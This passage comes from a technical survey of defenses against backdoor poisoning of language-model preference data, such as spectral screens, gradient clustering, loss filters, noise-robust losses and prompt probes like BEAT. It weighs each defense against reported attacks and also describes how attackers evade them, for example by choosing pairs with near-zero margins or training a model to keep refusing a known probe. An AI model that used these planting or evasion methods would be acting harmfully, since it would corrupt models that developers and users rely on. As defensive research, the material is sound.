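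With 5% poison, the condition requires a squared distance of at least 120σ², which puts the averages about 11 standard deviations apart. With 0.5%, it requires 1,200σ², or about 35 standard deviations. For a finite dataset, the constant rises from 6 to 10 and the thresholds become 200σ² and 2,000σ². The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants, so a screen can work with a smaller gap. The required gap still grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which shows why rare poison is hard to find this way.

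The $\varepsilon$ in the formula is the poisoned share of the group being centered. Those 250 images are only 0.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000, but they are about 5% of one class, so sorting by label makes the required squared distance ten times smaller. Preference pairs have no class labels to sort by, so if 0.5% of them are poisoned, $\varepsilon$ remains 0.5%.

### Clustering activations and gradients

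Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide the examples of each class into two groups instead of ranking them. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten dimensions and run k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether either is poison.

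The relative sizes of a class's two clusters give some evidence of whether it is poisoned. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while most classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The most reliable check was to train another network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but it tends to give poisoned ones the label of the class they originally came from.

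On handwritten digits with 10% poison, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also tested it on movie reviews by appending the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeling them negative. It recovered every poisoned review when these made up 10% of the negative class, so the method can work on text, at least for a small classifier with two labels. However, all of their tests poisoned 10–33% of a class, well above the rates that matter for preference data.

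Gradient clustering comes from work on a different kind of attack. The attacker makes changes to training pictures that are too small to see, optimized so that the pictures' gradients resemble the gradient of a target image with the wrong label. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that only about 8% of these pictures made the attack succeed when a network was trained from scratch. The gradients of these effective poisons become isolated early in training. Each poison starts from a different picture, and its gradient approaches the target's along a different path, so it soon resembles neither the gradients of its own class nor those of the other poisons.

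Their method, EPIC, removes isolated examples during training. After a few warm-up epochs, it picks medoids in each class, which are examples central to their neighborhoods and together make up 10–30% of the data. It assigns every example to the medoid with the nearest gradient, drops each medoid that attracts no other example, and repeats this every few epochs. To save computation, it uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.

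On CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of the strongest attack without a trigger from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, it reduced the success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. Yang and colleagues also tested the older screens on the attack without a trigger. Spectral signatures reduced its success rate to 10% and activation clustering reduced it to 11%, although both were designed to detect attacks with triggers.

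### Tests on poisoned preference pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the spectral method on a Mistral 7B policy trained by DPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned. They took embeddings from each of the last two layers in turn, found the top singular vector for the whole dataset, and flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest scores. The original rule would have flagged only 7.5%. Clean and poisoned pairs did not separate along the vector, and the filter failed to identify the poisoned ones. The model had already learned the backdoor, so a failed attack can't explain the lack of separation.

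The gradient test used a Llama 7B model, again with 5% poison. The last-layer gradients were grouped into 5 or 10 clusters after the second, third and fourth epochs. The clusters that were mostly poison contained between one and five points. At this poisoning rate, the dataset contains about 2,100 poisoned pairs, so removing those clusters would hardly weaken the attack.

The gradient test divided the data into only 5 or 10 clusters. EPIC, with medoids for 10–30% of the data, would divide this dataset into roughly 4,300 to 12,800 clusters and drop those with a single member. The test therefore showed that the poison didn't form a large group of its own, but it couldn't show whether many poisoned pairs are isolated at a finer scale.

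EPIC may also fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could beat it with effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, though they think this would be difficult with images. Preference poison might do this with no extra effort, because every poisoned pair contains the same trigger and trains the model toward the same reversal, so the gradients should have something in common. EPIC would not remove two poisoned pairs that ended up in the same cluster, even a small one. Nobody appears to have run EPIC itself on preference pairs with a trigger.

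### Label flips without a trigger

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested a wider range of defenses, but against an attacker who can only flip labels and cannot change the prompts. The attacker wants the reward model to favor or disfavor one particular outcome, such as a specific response to a prompt. The simplest method is to flip the labels of pairs that contain something close to that outcome. On a dataset of 30,000 question-answer pairs with judgments of harmfulness, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a 100% success rate against a reward model based on LLaMA 7B.

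The researchers borrowed four defenses. The first was spectral signatures. The second, Meta-Sift, uses repeated training to try to extract a clean subset, which took too much compute for the language model. The third, a loss filter, removed the pairs with the highest loss after a first round of training. The fourth, ALIBI, randomizes labels and then corrects statistically for the added noise. Besides the language task, the researchers used simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product ratings, flipping 1–10% of the labels in each.

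| Task | Spectral signatures | Loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, 0.3% flipped | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Simulated robots | little effect in most cases | little effect in most cases | helped in two of three environments |
| Atari games | generally ineffective | limited effect | limited effect, the most consistent of the three |
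| Amazon ratings | not very effective | not very effective | at 10% flipped, success fell from 100% to about 60% (favoring) or 40% (disfavoring) |

The language-model result comes from a single run because the task needed so much computation, whereas the other tasks had five runs each. It also isn't a fair trial of the spectral method, because Wu and colleagues used embeddings of the input instead of activations from the reward model they had trained on the poison. Input embeddings miss any signal that the reward model amplifies, and the method had already failed on raw inputs in the original image experiments. The flips were also so rare that the sufficient condition would require a squared distance of 2,000σ².

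They represented each pair by joining the embeddings of its two responses, with the preferred response first. If both responses discuss the same subject, that subject appears in both halves, so much of the variation between pairs comes from what people asked. Swapping the two responses changes only the order of the halves.

These results provide little evidence about triggers, since there was no trigger to find. They do show that a defense that helps on product ratings can do nothing for a language model. Wu and colleagues put more weight on how developers collect the data. An open safety dataset they cite has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest workers could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair, which doesn't depend on poisoned pairs looking unusual.

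### Why the groups may not separate

A low poisoning rate could explain the failure at 0.3%, but not the one at 5%. Spectral signatures removed most or all of the poison from CIFAR-10 classes in which about 5% of the images were poisoned, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found no separation with the same share across their whole dataset. A high share does not guarantee detection on images either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presents an attack whose poisoned images contain no visible trigger. In its tests of spectral signatures, the poisoned class was known and 100 of its 800 images (12.5%) were poisoned. The method found none of them for most of the class pairs tested and almost half for one pair, apparently because poisoned and clean images barely differed in the embeddings.

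The absence of classes is a better explanation, though not simply because preference data is varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", and their method still removed every car that the attacker had labeled as a pet. Chen and colleagues merged three digits into one class and again sorted almost everything correctly. Their explanation is that the network had to learn what separates the poison's original class from the target, but not the differences within a merged class, so those differences stay small in its last layer.

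A language model's representations are not simplified in this way. The model has to represent whether a text is a recipe or code in order to continue it, and preference training does not reward discarding that information. It is therefore plausible, though unproven, that topic accounts for most of the variance and that the top singular vector separates subjects instead of clean and poisoned pairs. Checking which pairs lie at the two ends of the vector would test this, as would repeating the method within groups of prompts about the same subject. Grouping would reduce the variance, but if the trigger is scattered over all subjects, poisoned pairs would make up no larger a share of any group than of the full dataset.

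Another probable factor is that a trigger by itself cancels out of the margin. A backdoored policy must still process the trigger somewhere, but training puts less pressure on it than on a classifier to make the resulting difference the largest one in its last layers.

### Other ways to represent a pair

Looking beyond the top singular vector might help. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) does this with embeddings from CodeBERT, a model of computer code, and cites an earlier study which found that spectral signatures catch fixed triggers in simple code models at high rates. If the leading directions in preference data reflect topic, the poison might show up in a later one. Checking more directions would also raise more false alarms, because each has its own extreme but clean examples.

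Screening could also use a language model's middle layers. A trigger could be clearer there, because the final layers mainly prepare the prediction of the next token. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the last two layers, a natural choice because late layers had worked best on images.

A defender could also take the embeddings from a reward model, which may discard more of the topic than a policy does because it has to compress each response into one score. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to reward models to find problematic or influential annotations in preference data. The paper also notes that most research on preference poisoning demonstrates vulnerabilities and neglects detection. No one appears to have published a test of middle layers or reward-model embeddings as a spectral screen for language-model preference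 pairs with a trigger.

The same is true of subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, the change that best fits preference data. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction cancels much of the topic, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the result.

A rough calculation suggests that even this gap would be small. It assumes that the embeddings come from a clean reward model that agrees with annotators on 73% of pairs, as Rando and Tramèr's did, and that the model's margins follow a bell curve. The average margin is then about 0.61 standard deviations above zero for honest pairs and equally far below zero for swapped ones. Along the direction that determines the reward, the squared distance between the groups is about 1.5σ², whereas the guarantee of separation at 5% poison requires 120σ². The poison would increase the variance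 in that direction by only 7%, and any strong topic could add more. The calculation doesn't cover a reward model trained on the poison, which may represent the trigger more strongly.

The closest experiment on other preference data is discouraging. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports testing statistical outlier detectors on poisoned preference pairs for an image generator. Some detectors did worse than chance. Those that used the reward did better, but at a 5% false positive rate they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for random flagging.

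Gradients can also be used to compute influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's performance. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to find biased labels in reward-model data. Finding a backdoor this way is difficult because the defender must choose the prompts on which to measure performance. Chen and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to earlier methods that judged training data by its effect on accuracy. A swapped pair with a trigger may do little harm on ordinary prompts, and the defender has no prompts with the trigger on which to measure its other effects.

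## Screening the data by loss and implicit reward

A pair's loss takes much less computation than its influence, and the defender doesn't have to choose any test prompts. Image researchers have proposed two kinds of loss filter. One removes the examples with the highest losses, on the theory that a wrong label is hard to fit. The other looks for poison among the examples with the lowest losses, on the theory that a backdoor is easy to learn. In preference data, whether the poisoned pairs have high or low losses depends on the model used to compute them.

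### What a classifier's loss reveals

In high-loss removal, the older method, the defender trains a classifier once, drops the examples with the highest losses, and trains again. A picture of a dog labeled "cat" conflicts with thousands of correctly labeled dogs, so a classifier that hasn't memorized the picture gives it a high loss. The method works if wrong labels are few and follow no pattern that the classifier could learn.

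Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, testing nine attacks separately. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster for stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates. The researchers consider the speed at which models learn triggers a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that was hard to learn would require far more poisoned data.

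Simply deleting the images with low losses is not enough, for two reasons that Li and colleagues give. The averages hide individual poisoned images with high losses, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Later in training, after about 20 epochs, many clean images also have low losses. Their own method therefore widens the gap first and then uses the suspects to undo the backdoor:

1. In early training, whenever an example's loss drops below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments), reverse the direction of training on it to push the loss back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones fall fast enough to get past it.
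2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.
3. For the rest of training, minimize the loss on the other examples and maximize it on the isolated ones.

The defense can work even if the isolated set misses most of the poisoned images, because they all share one trigger and one target class. Unlearning that link on a few of them weakens it for the rest. Isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of the data was poisoned. Across ten attacks on image classifiers, Li and colleagues report attack success close to random guessing and clean accuracy almost the same as that of a model trained on clean data.

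The method needs at least two changes for DPO. The first is a lower loss threshold. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of 2.30, well above the threshold of 0.5, but every DPO pair starts at 0.693 and falls below 0.5 once its margin reaches 0.43, so honest pairs would soon cross it too. The second is a different unlearning step, because the original relies on a target class. For preference pairs, a natural substitute is to swap the two responses of each isolated pair. This restores the honest label of a poisoned pair and teaches the policy to ignore the trigger, but it gives a clean pair a wrong label. There seems to be no full trial of this version on triggered preference pairs, though plain low-loss removal has been tested.

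### Loss and implicit reward give the same ranking

Write $m$ for a pair's implicit-reward margin, so that its DPO loss is $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of this function is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

which is negative for every value of $m$. A larger margin always means a smaller loss. The 10% of pairs with the highest losses are therefore exactly the 10% with the lowest margins, and a detector that ranks pairs by implicit-reward margin is a loss filter under another name. For a given policy and reference model, changing β doesn't alter the order either, because it multiplies every margin by the same factor. The same equivalence holds for a separate reward model and its margins.

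Swapping the responses in a pair changes its loss by exactly the margin:

$$L(-m) = L(m) + m$$

The honest pair with a margin of 2.0, for instance, went from a loss of 0.127 to 2.127.

Implicit reward still gives a defender some information that the loss doesn't. The defender can check the reward of the chosen response on its own, or whether a margin has the same sign under two models.

The equivalence also depends on the training loss. IPO, an alternative to DPO, penalizes the squared distance between a pair's difference in log-ratios and a fixed target, so its loss rises again once that difference exceeds the target. A filter that flags pairs with high IPO loss would catch some of the most clear-cut honest pairs along with the swapped ones.

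### Which model computes the margin

The same swapped pair can be at the top, the bottom or the middle of the ranking, depending on the scoring model.

| Scoring model | Margin of an honest pair | Margin of a swapped pair with the trigger | Filter that might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the first step of DPO | zero | zero | none |
| Clean scorer | usually positive | usually negative | remove high losses |
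| Policy that has learned the trigger | usually positive | usually positive | remove low losses, if the poison has unusually large margins |

Random labeling errors are easier to handle. A model trained on data with 5% random errors mostly learns the majority preference, and the wrongly labeled pairs keep negative margins until the model memorizes them individually. The defender can also split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. This fails against a trigger because every part contains the trigger and every model learns it. A filter that finds random errors may miss a backdoor completely.

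Splitting the data by annotator might avoid this problem. If one dishonest annotator wrote all the poisoned prompts, a model trained on everyone else's pairs would not have been trained on the trigger, so it could serve as a clean scorer for that annotator's pairs. The defender would need records of who labeled each pair, and several annotators sharing one trigger could defeat the check.

Even a clean scorer makes many mistakes on individual pairs. Suppose, as before, that it agrees with honest annotators 73% of the time and that its margins follow a bell curve. If an attacker swaps a random 5% of the pairs and the defender removes the 10% with the lowest margins, the filter catches about 43% of the poison. In the Anthropic split that several studies share, roughly 1,200 of the 2,127 poisoned pairs would remain, making up 3.1% of the remaining data. The filter would catch much more of the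 poison if the attacker chose pairs with large margins. If the attacker and the defender rank the pairs with the same model, swapping moves those pairs from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the filter removes almost all of them.

### Loss filters on poisoned DPO data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both kinds of filter with a Mistral 7B policy trained on 5% poison (the last row of the table). They chose the poisoned pairs at random, by margin under a clean policy, or by gradient. In the gradient version, they computed the average gradient of a clean policy and poisoned the pairs whose gradients pointed furthest in that direction.

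Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest losses missed most of the poison, whether the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, by margin or by gradient. Removing the pairs with the lowest losses caught about 60% of the poison chosen by margin but did poorly on the other two kinds. Loss and margin give the same ranking, so these results also count against detectors that rank pairs by the suspect policy's implicit-reward margin.

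Learning speed may explain why only one kind of poison had low losses. When the 4% of pairs to poison were chosen by margin, the trigger lowered a clean reward model's score for Llama 2's responses by 5.42 after two epochs, close to its effect after five. When they were chosen at random, the drop after two epochs was only 0.41. The model learned the stronger attack sooner, as Li and colleagues found for images. It is also likely that the model can easily tell apart the responses in pairs with large honest margins, so it can assign them large margins in the reversed direction too.

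A 60% detection rate would still leave many poisoned pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the share of data removed only for the high-loss filter, where it was 10%. If the low-loss filter also removed 10%, it would discard 4,254 of the 42,537 pairs, including 1,276 of the 2,127 poisoned ones. It would also discard nearly 3,000 clean pairs, a false positive rate of 7.4%. The remaining 38,283 pairs would include 851 poisoned ones, or 2.2%. In the attack experiments, poisoning 1% of pairs, chosen by margin, was enough to backdoor all three models. The surviving 851 may do less damage per pair because the policy had fitted them less well, but they are twice the 425 pairs used in that 1% attack.

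Supervised fine-tuning gives a much clearer signal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes backdoors planted through benchmark-related training data, in which a trigger makes the model give a fixed answer choice, a negative sentiment label or a refusal. After training a model on the poisoned data for two epochs, the researchers ranked the examples by output loss, treating high loss as suspicious. They measured the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. High-loss filtering scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on the three tasks because poisoned examples almost always had lower losses than clean ones. Flagging low losses instead would have scored 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000.

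These near-perfect figures do not apply to preference data. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how probable the model makes the recorded output, and the poisoned outputs were highly repetitive. A DPO loss measures the gap between two responses, and the responses vary from pair to pair. Still, the comparison suggests that a defender using a policy trained on suspect data should inspect both ends of the ranking.

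The same researchers tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They flagged the inputs with the highest perplexity under GPT-2, which caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two at a false positive rate of up to 5%. The poisoned inputs were more fluent than the clean ones. Two of the three triggers were ordinary topics, so the attacker had no reason to insert strange words.

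### Poison with ordinary margins

An attacker who expects a loss filter can avoid pairs with extreme margins. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RankPoison, a label-swapping attack that does this, although mainly to leave the model's safety intact. The attack makes a model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. It starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response and keeps those whose loss under a clean reward model would change least if the labels were swapped. That change equals the absolute value of the margin, so these are the pairs whose margins are closest to zero. The attack then swaps the labels on those with the greatest difference in length.

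Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a safety dataset this way, trained a LLaMA 7B reward model on it, and used the reward model to train a policy. As a defense, they removed the 5% of examples with the highest training losses and trained again.

| Policy | Average answer, tokens | Answers longer than the clean policy's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
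| RankPoison, after removing high losses | 76.8 | 65.3% | 12.0% |
| RankPoison without the preference for close calls | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The filter removed about 40% of the increase in length, but harmful answers became more common, probably because the pairs with the highest losses included difficult honest examples that the reward model needed to learn about safety. The attacker gives up some of the increase in length to stay concealed. Swapping pairs without regard to their margins (last row) made the answers much longer, but it also produced harmful answers at more than twice the clean policy's rate, which a developer might notice in ordinary testing.

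None of the filtered runs had a trigger. Wang and colleagues built a triggered version, in which questions beginning with "How" get longer answers, but they tested the loss filter only on the untriggered version. A clean scorer would have trouble with the selected pairs in either version, because its margins for them are close to zero before and after the swap.

The poison in *The Alignment Illusion*, an attack on image generators, is even harder to screen out because annotators can label it honestly. The attacker imperceptibly alters a good picture until an image encoder represents it much like a picture containing some unwanted feature, then submits it for annotation alongside a visibly worse picture. In a small blind study, people preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of pairs, as the attacker intends. Training on such pairs links an ordinary word in the prompt to the hidden feature,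 for example "CEO" to baldness.

The researchers tried to find these pairs with a reward model trained on clean data. Scoring each pair by the reward of the chosen picture gave an AUROC of 0.657, and scoring it by the margin, which is equivalent to the loss, gave 0.670. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold a defender would actually use, the chosen reward caught 8.6% of the poison (the rate mentioned earlier) and the margin caught only 4.5%, slightly worse than random flagging. A distance measure on the chosen picture's embedding did better, with an AUROC of 0.808 and 23.8% of the poison caught, but the researchers warn that it may partly have detected differences between the programs that generated the clean and poisoned pictures.

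Invisible pixel changes have no exact equivalent in text, so these figures have little relevance to a trigger like SUDO. They are more relevant to content injection, where a fair annotator might also prefer the attacker's response.

### A clean reward model as filter and as judge

Text experiments with injected content confirm that a clean reward model often ranks responses as the attacker does. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light, without planting a trigger. They had the language model PaLM 2 write responses that were similar to good existing ones but mentioned the subject. They then added three kinds of poisoned pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and to SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes.

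The table shows how often a reward model trained without the poison gave the higher score to the response marked as chosen, averaged over all subjects and both sentiments.

| Chosen response, compared with the rejected one | Anthropic data | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pairs | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Attacker's response, compared with an originally rejected one | 57.7% | 79.9% |
| Attacker's response, compared with one in the opposite sentiment | 49.7% | 49.3% |
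| Originally rejected response, compared with one in the opposite sentiment | 42.3% | 20.1% |

On SHP, the clean model agreed more often with the most common kind of poisoned pair than with honest pairs. Flagging pairs with margins below zero would therefore catch a larger share of the honest pairs than of these poisoned ones. In the full mixture that Baumgärtner and colleagues injected, the clean model would have disagreed with about 40% of the poisoned pairs on SHP and 48% on the Anthropic data, compared with 27–28% of honest pairs. Since the poison was only 1% of SHP, flagging every disagreement there would catch about 1,400 poisoned pairs along with more than 95,000 honest ones.

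The same kind of reward model was more useful later in training. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policies by best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on those picks. They had a clean reward model, in place of the poisoned one, choose among responses from poisoned policies. At first it rarely picked responses that mentioned the subject, even though the policy had written some and the poisoned reward model favored them. It started to pick them only when most of the candidates mentioned the subject.

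A reward model used to filter data must recognize individual poisoned pairs among many honest disagreements, while one used to judge responses only has to not consistently prefer the attacker's content. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that, with one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred the attacker's response to the original good one in at least 82.8% of cases. The clean reward models preferred it in 22.2% of cases on the Anthropic data and 64.7% on SHP.

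The researchers therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised fine-tuning data. Their evidence comes from a simulation, since they did not train a policy further on the clean model's choices. This separation isn't possible in DPO, because the pairs that may contain poison also define the implicit reward. A developer using DPO could use a clean reward model to check the finished policy's responses, but the check would not affect training.

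### Preferring a response without writing it

A policy can learn the attacker's preference almost perfectly and still rarely produce the behavior the attacker wants. The study of benchmark attacks included a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The trigger was the topic of AI, and in each poisoned pair the chosen response criticized AI and the rejected one did not. The researchers counted the poisoned training pairs for which the model made the chosen response more probable, and separately measured how often the model criticized AI on new prompts about it.

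| Model | Prefers the attacker's response, before DPO | After DPO | Criticizes AI on new prompts, before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests that DPO's relative objective is the reason, since a wider gap between two responses doesn't make the model likely to write either. Comparing the two responses in each pair reveals the preference, but the defender would need to know which pairs are poisoned to read it as a sign of poisoning, because honest pairs should also show a strong preference for the chosen response after training.

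The figures from before DPO may be more useful for screening. They compare plain log-probabilities, which are not zero at the start as the implicit reward is. In nearly all poisoned pairs, the starting models gave a much higher log-probability to the response marked as rejected. If they did so for only about half of the honest pairs, the starting model could serve as a clean scorer, with no need to train one. But the study gives no figure for honest pairs. The log-probability of a whole response also falls with its length, so the result might only mean that the attacker's responses were longer.

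CleanGen, a 2024 defense for text generation, instead works after training, while the suspect model generates text. It divides each token's probability under the suspect model by its probability under a reference model. If the ratio is large, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. When the reference is the frozen copy from DPO, the log of this ratio, summed over all tokens and multiplied by β, is the implicit reward of the response.

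A token-by-token rule can miss a large log-ratio that is spread evenly over a long response, because each token changes too little. A jailbreak backdoor might be easier to detect, since the difference could be concentrated in the first few words, where the model either refuses or begins to comply. Preference training on clean data also changes those words, because its purpose is often to teach the model to refuse. A defender would have to check that the replacement tokens don't undo that training.

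### Losses designed for noisy labels

A developer could also keep all the data and use a loss that tolerates wrong labels. rDPO assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the prompt, and corrects for the expected errors:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the assumption holds, the average of this loss over random swaps equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. Substituting $L(-m) = L(m) + m$ gives a simpler form:

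$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

rDPO's extra term pushes the policy a little harder toward every recorded label. This helps when errors are random, because most labels are correct and the errors cancel on average. A trigger, however, concentrates the errors. If the attacker's word occurs only in poisoned pairs, every label on a triggered prompt is reversed, with no correct labels to offset them, so rDPO also pushes the policy harder toward the attacker's preference.

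A related loss, cDPO, softens the labels by treating each one as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its loss simplifies to $L(m) + \varepsilon m$, so raising the margin lowers the loss only up to a point, which is 2.94 when ε = 0.05. This limits how strongly the policy can learn the reversed preference, but it doesn't restore the honest preference.

Fu and colleagues compared five losses using a trigger, and their results fit this reasoning. The first three columns of figures show how far the trigger lowered the targeted quality score compared with a clean model, measured in points rather than shares of prompts. The last column shows how much the poisoned model's helpfulness score differed from the clean model's without the trigger.

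| Loss | Helpfulness attack | Harmlessness attack | Average | Helpfulness change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 12.32 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 8.93 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 9.04 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 8.54 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 21.36 |

rDPO gave almost no protection on average and did slightly worse than DPO against the helpfulness attack. IPO looks better, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it helps by reducing overfitting. But if its 21-point change without the trigger was a drop, which the published score doesn't reveal, most of IPO's 29.53 points were a general loss of quality, and the trigger itself added only about 8. The attack would then be easier to notice, which is some benefit to a defender, but the model would be worse for everyone.

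Tests without a trigger also give mixed results when the label errors depend on the content of the responses. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels were biased toward harmful responses. A clean reward model then scored the trained models' responses, with higher scores meaning more harm. rDPO was less harmful than DPO at 5% noise (3.38 against 3.51) but more harmful at 15% (3.96 against 3.67). cDPO was worse than DPO at 5% but better at the two higher rates. IPO was better than DPO at all three, though only slightly at 15%. *SAFER* mentions other recent methods for cleaning preference data, including COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which use heuristics or groups of models. Success against ordinary noise wouldn't show that these methods find triggers.

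Afzali and colleagues' method, CNRPO, did best in this test, with scores from 2.54 to 2.94. It uses a backdoor. The developer first collects a small dataset that shows the unwanted bias and adds their own marker to its prompts. Training on this data teaches the model to show the bias when the marker is present. In the main training run, the loss uses the marked version of each prompt to measure how strongly the biased behavior favors the recorded label. A pair has less influence on the policy if a bias toward harmful responses already explains its label, and more if the label goes against that bias.

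Afzali and colleagues did not test CNRPO on data with an attacker's trigger. In principle, it could weaken a jailbreak backdoor without knowing the trigger, because a swapped pair still favors the harmful response whatever word the attacker added to the prompt. The developer would have to guess in advance what type of behavior the backdoor triggers and have examples of it. That is realistic for jailbreaks, but a developer who prepared for harmful answers would get no protection from a backdoor that inserts a brand name. The attacker's trigger might also interfere with the developer's marker when both are in the same prompt.

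## Filtering prompts and perturbing inputs

Loss filters compare the two responses in a pair, but a defender can also examine the prompt, because the trigger has to appear there both in the poisoned data and whenever someone uses the backdoor. Some defenses look for text in the prompt that seems out of place. Others change the prompt before giving it to the model and check how its output changes.

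### STRIP on images and on text

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, makes use of a side effect of strong triggers. If a yellow square makes a classifier answer "speed limit" whatever else the picture shows, that answer should survive large changes to the rest of the picture. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and records the probability $p_n(c)$ that the classifier gives to each class $c$ for the $n$th blend. The score is the average entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

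$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_n(c)\,\log_2 p_n(c)$$

STRIP flags the image if $H$ is unusually low. For example, a classifier with ten classes might assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three classes for a blended clean image, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. If a trigger keeps one class at 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.11 bits.

A chat model has no fixed classes over which to compute this entropy. A model jailbroken by a trigger complies with each prompt, but the text of its answer is different every time.

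Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tried a simple adaptation of STRIP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a "SUDO" backdoor. They added the question "how do I learn to fly a kite?" to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the answer's first word changed. The changes overlapped heavily between prompts with and without the trigger. A likely reason is that the model refuses a plain harmful request and complies with a triggered one whether or not the kite question is added, so the probabilities change little in both cases. The backdoor was planted through supervised fine-tuning, and the result might differ for one planted through preference data.

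### Watching for a lost refusal

The method that Yi and colleagues propose instead, BEAT, looks for a change where STRIP looks for stability. It tests whether the incoming prompt alters the model's answer to a different prompt:

1. Choose a probe, which is a harmful request that the model refuses consistently.
2. Sample ten answers to the probe, each ten tokens long, and store them.
3. Attach the incoming prompt to the end of the probe and sample ten more answers.
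4. Convert the answers to embeddings and measure the distance between the two sets.
5. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold.

If the incoming prompt contains a trigger, the model also stops refusing the probe. Without the trigger, the model usually still refuses the probe, whether the incoming prompt is harmless or harmful. Ten tokens are enough to detect a refusal because these models normally refuse in their first few words.

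Yi and colleagues tested this version directly on preference-poisoned models. They used five Llama 2 7B models that Rando, Tramèr and others had backdoored through poisoned human feedback and released for a competition to find the triggers. On two sets of harmful requests, BEAT detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%, and its AUROC was between 0.991 and 1.000.

The tests of BEAT against attackers who know about it used backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning. When the attacker knew the exact probe and trained the model to keep refusing it, the AUROC fell to 0.43. Yi and colleagues reply that a defender can keep the probe secret and change it often. When the attacker trained the model to open with a refusal and then comply, the AUROC fell to 0.47, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 brought it back to 0.96.

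BEAT also detected ordinary jailbreak prompts on a model with no planted backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. This is useful for a company running a chatbot, but it means a flagged prompt doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. The method would probably miss a trigger that makes the model mention Tesla, since such a trigger is unlikely to stop the model from refusing the probe.

### A reward score in place of a class

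A clean reward model could cover more kinds of behavior because it can score any response. The defender would perturb the prompt, have the policy answer both the original and perturbed versions, and check whether the score changes sharply.

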